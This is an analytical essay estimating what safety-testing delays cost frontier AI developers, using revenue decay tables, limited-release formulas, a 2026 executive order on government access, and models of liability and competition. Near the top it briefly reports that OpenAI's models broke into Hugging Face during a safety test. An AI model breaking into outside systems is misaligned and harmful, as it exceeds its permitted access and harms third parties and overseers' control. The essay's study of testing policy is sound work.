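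Testing can also start before training ends, which reduces the sales lost to delay as long as it doesn't slow the training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some evaluators want outside tests during training for safety reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer has it. A week before the article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

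The drawback of testing early is that the model keeps changing, so the developer still has to check the finished version. OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of the final one, according to *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a blog post about a Financial Times report. If four weeks of early testing leave one week of final checks, the release is delayed by one week, which costs 6.8 percent of lifetime revenue instead of 24 percent.

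A developer can sometimes shorten a safety step by spending more money on it. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage that they reach before they have asked all their questions. A developer that loses $40 million of profit a week, the middle of the range for Fable 5, loses about $5.7 million a day, so raising the cap would be worth almost any plausible computing bill if it saved a day.

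The same goes for better tests. One company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test, which would require unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten of them would cost no more than about four hours of the delay. (The firm's chief executive had another objection, which was that it would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.)

#### Limited releases

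A developer that sells to some customers while it finishes testing loses only the sales to everyone else:

loss = (1 − k) × loss from a full delay

Here k is the early customers' share of the model's sales. If the 20 or so companies with early access to GPT-5.6 accounted for a tenth of sales, a 13-day preview would cost 11 percent of the version's lifetime revenue, compared with 12 percent for withholding it from everyone for the same period. The true k may be higher, since a few large companies can use as many tokens as thousands of small ones.

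How much a developer learns from a preview depends on who takes part. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this with a simple formula:

chance of learning about the risks = (number of users / κ)^α

κ is the number of users that would reveal the risks with certainty, and α determines how much a small group reveals. If α is 0.5, a quarter of κ gives an even chance, and one percent of κ gives a 10 percent chance. With α close to zero, a handful of users is enough. For misuse, the number of users is probably the wrong thing to count. Trusted partners have little reason to attack anyone with the model, so a preview needs hired attackers as well.

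A developer can also release the model to everyone with a strict filter and loosen it later. If the filter drives away 5 percent of sales for 60 days, the developer loses about 2.3 percent of lifetime revenue, compared with 45 percent if it holds the model back for that long. This works only if the filter is already good enough for release. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which has delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

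A pause like that has no fixed length, and its expected cost is a little lower than the cost of a pause of average length, because later weeks of delay cost less than early ones. If fixing a filter is equally likely to take two weeks or ten, the expected loss is 32 percent of lifetime revenue, compared with 34 percent for a delay of exactly six weeks.

### How long testing takes

The public evidence on testing times comes mostly from people who think the times are too short. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months in. For o3, they expected to get less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly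 prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* gives these details, along with OpenAI's reply that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests.

By July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they, too, had days instead of weeks to test models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organization METR, linked this to testers' dependence on the developers. Chan said testers have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies give access voluntarily.

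The decay rate helps explain why OpenAI cut its testing from months to days. At 0.07 a week in a flat market, six months of testing between the end of training and the release would cost 84 percent of a version's lifetime revenue, while a week would cost 7 percent. GPT-4 led the field for almost a year after its release, so OpenAI risked far less revenue by testing for longer in 2022 and 2023. The higher cost of waiting now doesn't show that a few days of testing are enough. Whether OpenAI has saved revenue by accepting more risk depends on whether its automated tests find in days what people used to find in months, and neither the reports nor OpenAI's reply settles that.

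### The cost of 14, 30, 60 and 90 days

Safety steps of four lengths came up repeatedly in the policy debates of 2026. The table shows the share of a version's lifetime revenue that would be lost if each step delayed the public release by its full length. The growth rates, in log points a year, are those of OpenAI (1.1), Anthropic (1.5) and OpenRouter's paid market (2.53). The last column shows the profit lost on a model that sells like Fable 5, starting from $30 million to $50 million in the first week.

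| Delay | Flat market | Growth of 1.1 | Growth of 1.5 | Growth of 2.53 | Profit lost, flat market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 9% | 8% | 4% | $55–95 million |
| 30 days | 26% | 19% | 16% | 9% | $110–185 million |
| 60 days | 45% | 34% | 30% | 17% | $195–320 million |
| 90 days | 59% | 47% | 41% | 24% | $255–425 million |

At Anthropic's growth rate, a 90-day delay loses $300 million to $500 million. The percentage lost is lower when customers switch more slowly. At a decay of 0.046 a week in a flat market, delays of 30, 60 and 90 days cost 18, 33 and 45 percent, respectively.

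The rows for longer delays are also less reliable, because they assume that revenue declines smoothly, while real competition increases abruptly when a new model is released. If Fable 5 had been 60 days late, for example, it would have come out after Opus 5, Anthropic's own cheaper substitute, and Anthropic might not have released it at all.

#### Thirty days of government access

The 30-day figure comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It instructs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities, under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the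 order says that nothing in this part of it authorizes a mandatory license.

An earlier draft of the executive order, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the release had to wait the whole period, cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 would save the developer a third of a version's lifetime revenue in a flat market, and cutting it to 14 would save another 13 percent.

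The 30 days of government access are a maximum, and a developer can run its own tests and set up servers during that time, so the real delay to sales may be close to zero. But the period ends with a release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days of government access followed by 14 days with partners would cost 36 percent if no other work filled that time and the partners bought very little.

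#### The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal

Amodei's proposed wait restricts a new model's use in AI research, not its public release, so it would not cost the 45 to 59 percent in the table. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself as one of five principles for a federal law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the recommended 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's own 14 days as a sign of commercial pressure.

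Any loss from a delay comes from slower progress on later models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would without it. If a 60-day delay took away all of that help, it would set research back by roughly 30 days at most. The real loss is smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model.

A developer that waited alone would then fall up to 30 days behind. If it lost share as fast as a developer that stops releasing, it would be down by up to 16 percent of its share until it caught up. If a law made every closed developer wait, only open-weight models would gain on them, and each developer would lose at most about 4 percent of its share. The maximum loss from Anthropic's 14 days on its own is roughly the same.

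Anthropic's other announcement that day could cost it far more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has postponed pretraining, the main training run, of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If this pipeline slip delays the release of the model and its successors by six weeks, Anthropic's share would at first be about 21 percent lower. At a catch-up rate of 0.6 log points a year, the total loss would be about 18 weeks of company revenue, or nine if only half of that revenue is easy to lose. Both totals would be smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time. By comparison, releasing one finished version six weeks late costs a third of that version's revenue.

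### When a week of testing pays for itself

A week of testing is worth its cost if the harm it can be expected to prevent is larger than the profit it gives up. The expected harm prevented is

p × q × f × H

where p is the chance that the model, released now, causes a serious incident, q is the chance that another week of testing finds the problem, f is the chance that the developer can then fix it, and H is the damage.

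Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing an incident that does $10 billion of damage. Another week of safety work has a 30 percent chance of finding the problem, and the fix works 80 percent of the time. The week then prevents $48 million of expected damage. If the delay costs $40 million of profit, the expected net benefit is $8 million. At that cost, the week breaks even if it cuts the chance of an incident by 0.4 percentage points, from 2 percent to 1.6 percent.

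The next table changes one input at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Expected damage prevented | Profit given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Chance of an incident is 0.5 percent | 12 | 40 | −28 |
| Chance of an incident is 5 percent | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Week has a 10 percent chance of finding the problem | 16 | 40 | −24 |
| Damage is $2 billion | 10 | 40 | −30 |
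| Damage is $50 billion | 240 | 40 | 200 |
| Week costs $12 million | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Week costs $95 million | 48 | 95 | −47 |

The last two rows are the extremes for Fable 5, so the uncertainty in the cost is only eightfold. Estimates of the chance and size of a disaster can differ by much more, so two people who agree on the cost of a week's delay can still disagree about whether to wait.

The same comparison suggests stopping when another week of testing would cost more than the damage it would prevent. If each week finds 30 percent of the remaining problems, the second week prevents $34 million of damage but costs $37 million, so the developer should stop after one. With damage of $50 billion, it should test for seven weeks. This assumes that most problems turn up early, which may be wrong for a new kind of model, since testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

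H should include only the damage that a later release would avoid. If the developer can switch the model off once trouble starts, H is the damage done before the shutdown. Developers can't switch off an open-weight model, so H is larger and a week of testing is worth more. H should exclude a break-in during a safety test, like the one at Hugging Face, because postponing the release would not have prevented it.

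### The developer's loss and society's

Part of what a developer loses by delaying a release is not a loss to anyone else, because some customers buy from a rival, which keeps the profit. But those customers use a model they like less, and others go without one.

Zhang and colleagues find that a small improvement in a developer's capability takes profit from rivals equal to 0.74 times the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. In their model, this ratio depends only on market shares. When a developer with 27 percent of the market loses customers, 74 percent of them go to its two main rivals and the rest go to the outside option, mainly open-weight models. Customers who switch from the outside option benefit from the improvement without reducing either rival's profit.

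A short delay works like a small, temporary drop in capability. By the paper's formulas, for every $100 of profit the developer gives up, rivals gain about $50 and customers lose about $67 of benefit, so society loses about $117 in total. Leaving safety aside, a week's delay therefore costs society slightly more than it costs the developer, even though much of the developer's lost business moves to its rivals.

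The exact ratio is uncertain, ranging from 0.15 to 0.89 depending on the margin and on how strongly customers respond to price. At Anthropic's 85 percent margin, which is above the range the paper considers, it would be as high as 0.94. The ratio stays below one in all these cases, so the direction of the result is fairly solid. But the analysis takes rivals' plans as given. It also leaves out safety harms, so its conclusion that developers invest too little in capability doesn't show how long they should test.

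Including harm changes the comparison, because a developer rarely pays for all the damage its model does. In the invented example, a week's delay costs society $47 million and prevents $48 million of damage, so it is just worthwhile. A developer that expected to pay a fifth of the damage would spend $40 million to save itself less than $10 million, so it would release without the delay. On these figures, its interests match society's only if it expects to pay about 85 percent of the damage. If rivals' models have weaker safeguards, some of the harm may also move to them with the customers, making the delay less useful to society.

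#### Models that include harm

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive a similar condition for a developer with no competitors. Its timing is right for society when

(damage the developer does not pay for) / (damage it pays for) = (customers' benefit) / (developer's profit)

If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the developer gets a third of the total benefit, so it should pay a third of the damage. If it pays less, it releases too early, and if it pays more, it waits too long.

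They then add a second developer. Each can release now, which reveals whether its model is safe, or test privately and release later. Whoever releases first wins a larger share of the market. If one model is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. Both developers may then release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. In some cases, each releases early only because it expects the other to. When private tests are poor, a developer may instead hold back and let its rival take the risk of releasing first to learn whether the technology is safe.

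Which of the two prevails depends on how much the first mover gains. Choi and colleagues attribute this gain to user data, faster internal research and switching costs. OpenRouter's sales suggest that the advantage is short for any single version, since a version loses half its share in twelve weeks. That weakens the case for a race somewhat, but a developer that uses its best model to build the next one may keep its lead for longer.

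The obvious remedy is to make developers pay for the damage, and Amodei wants any new law to leave existing liability intact. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that developers should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone won't ensure safety. A developer that took reasonable care would pay nothing, so how much liability encourages another week of testing depends largely on whether a court would consider it careless to skip that week.

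Guerreiro and colleagues show why even full liability can fail. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their models will do. A developer that puts the chance of an incident at 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent expects the week to prevent only $12 million of damage, so it would release even if it had to pay for all the damage. Taxing the expected damage in advance can correct the final release decision but may make developers test too much beforehand. They propose a regulator that first either approves the release or requires a test on a set number of users, and after the test either allows the full release or withdraws the model. The June executive order gives the US government the early access such a regulator would need, but not the power to block a release.
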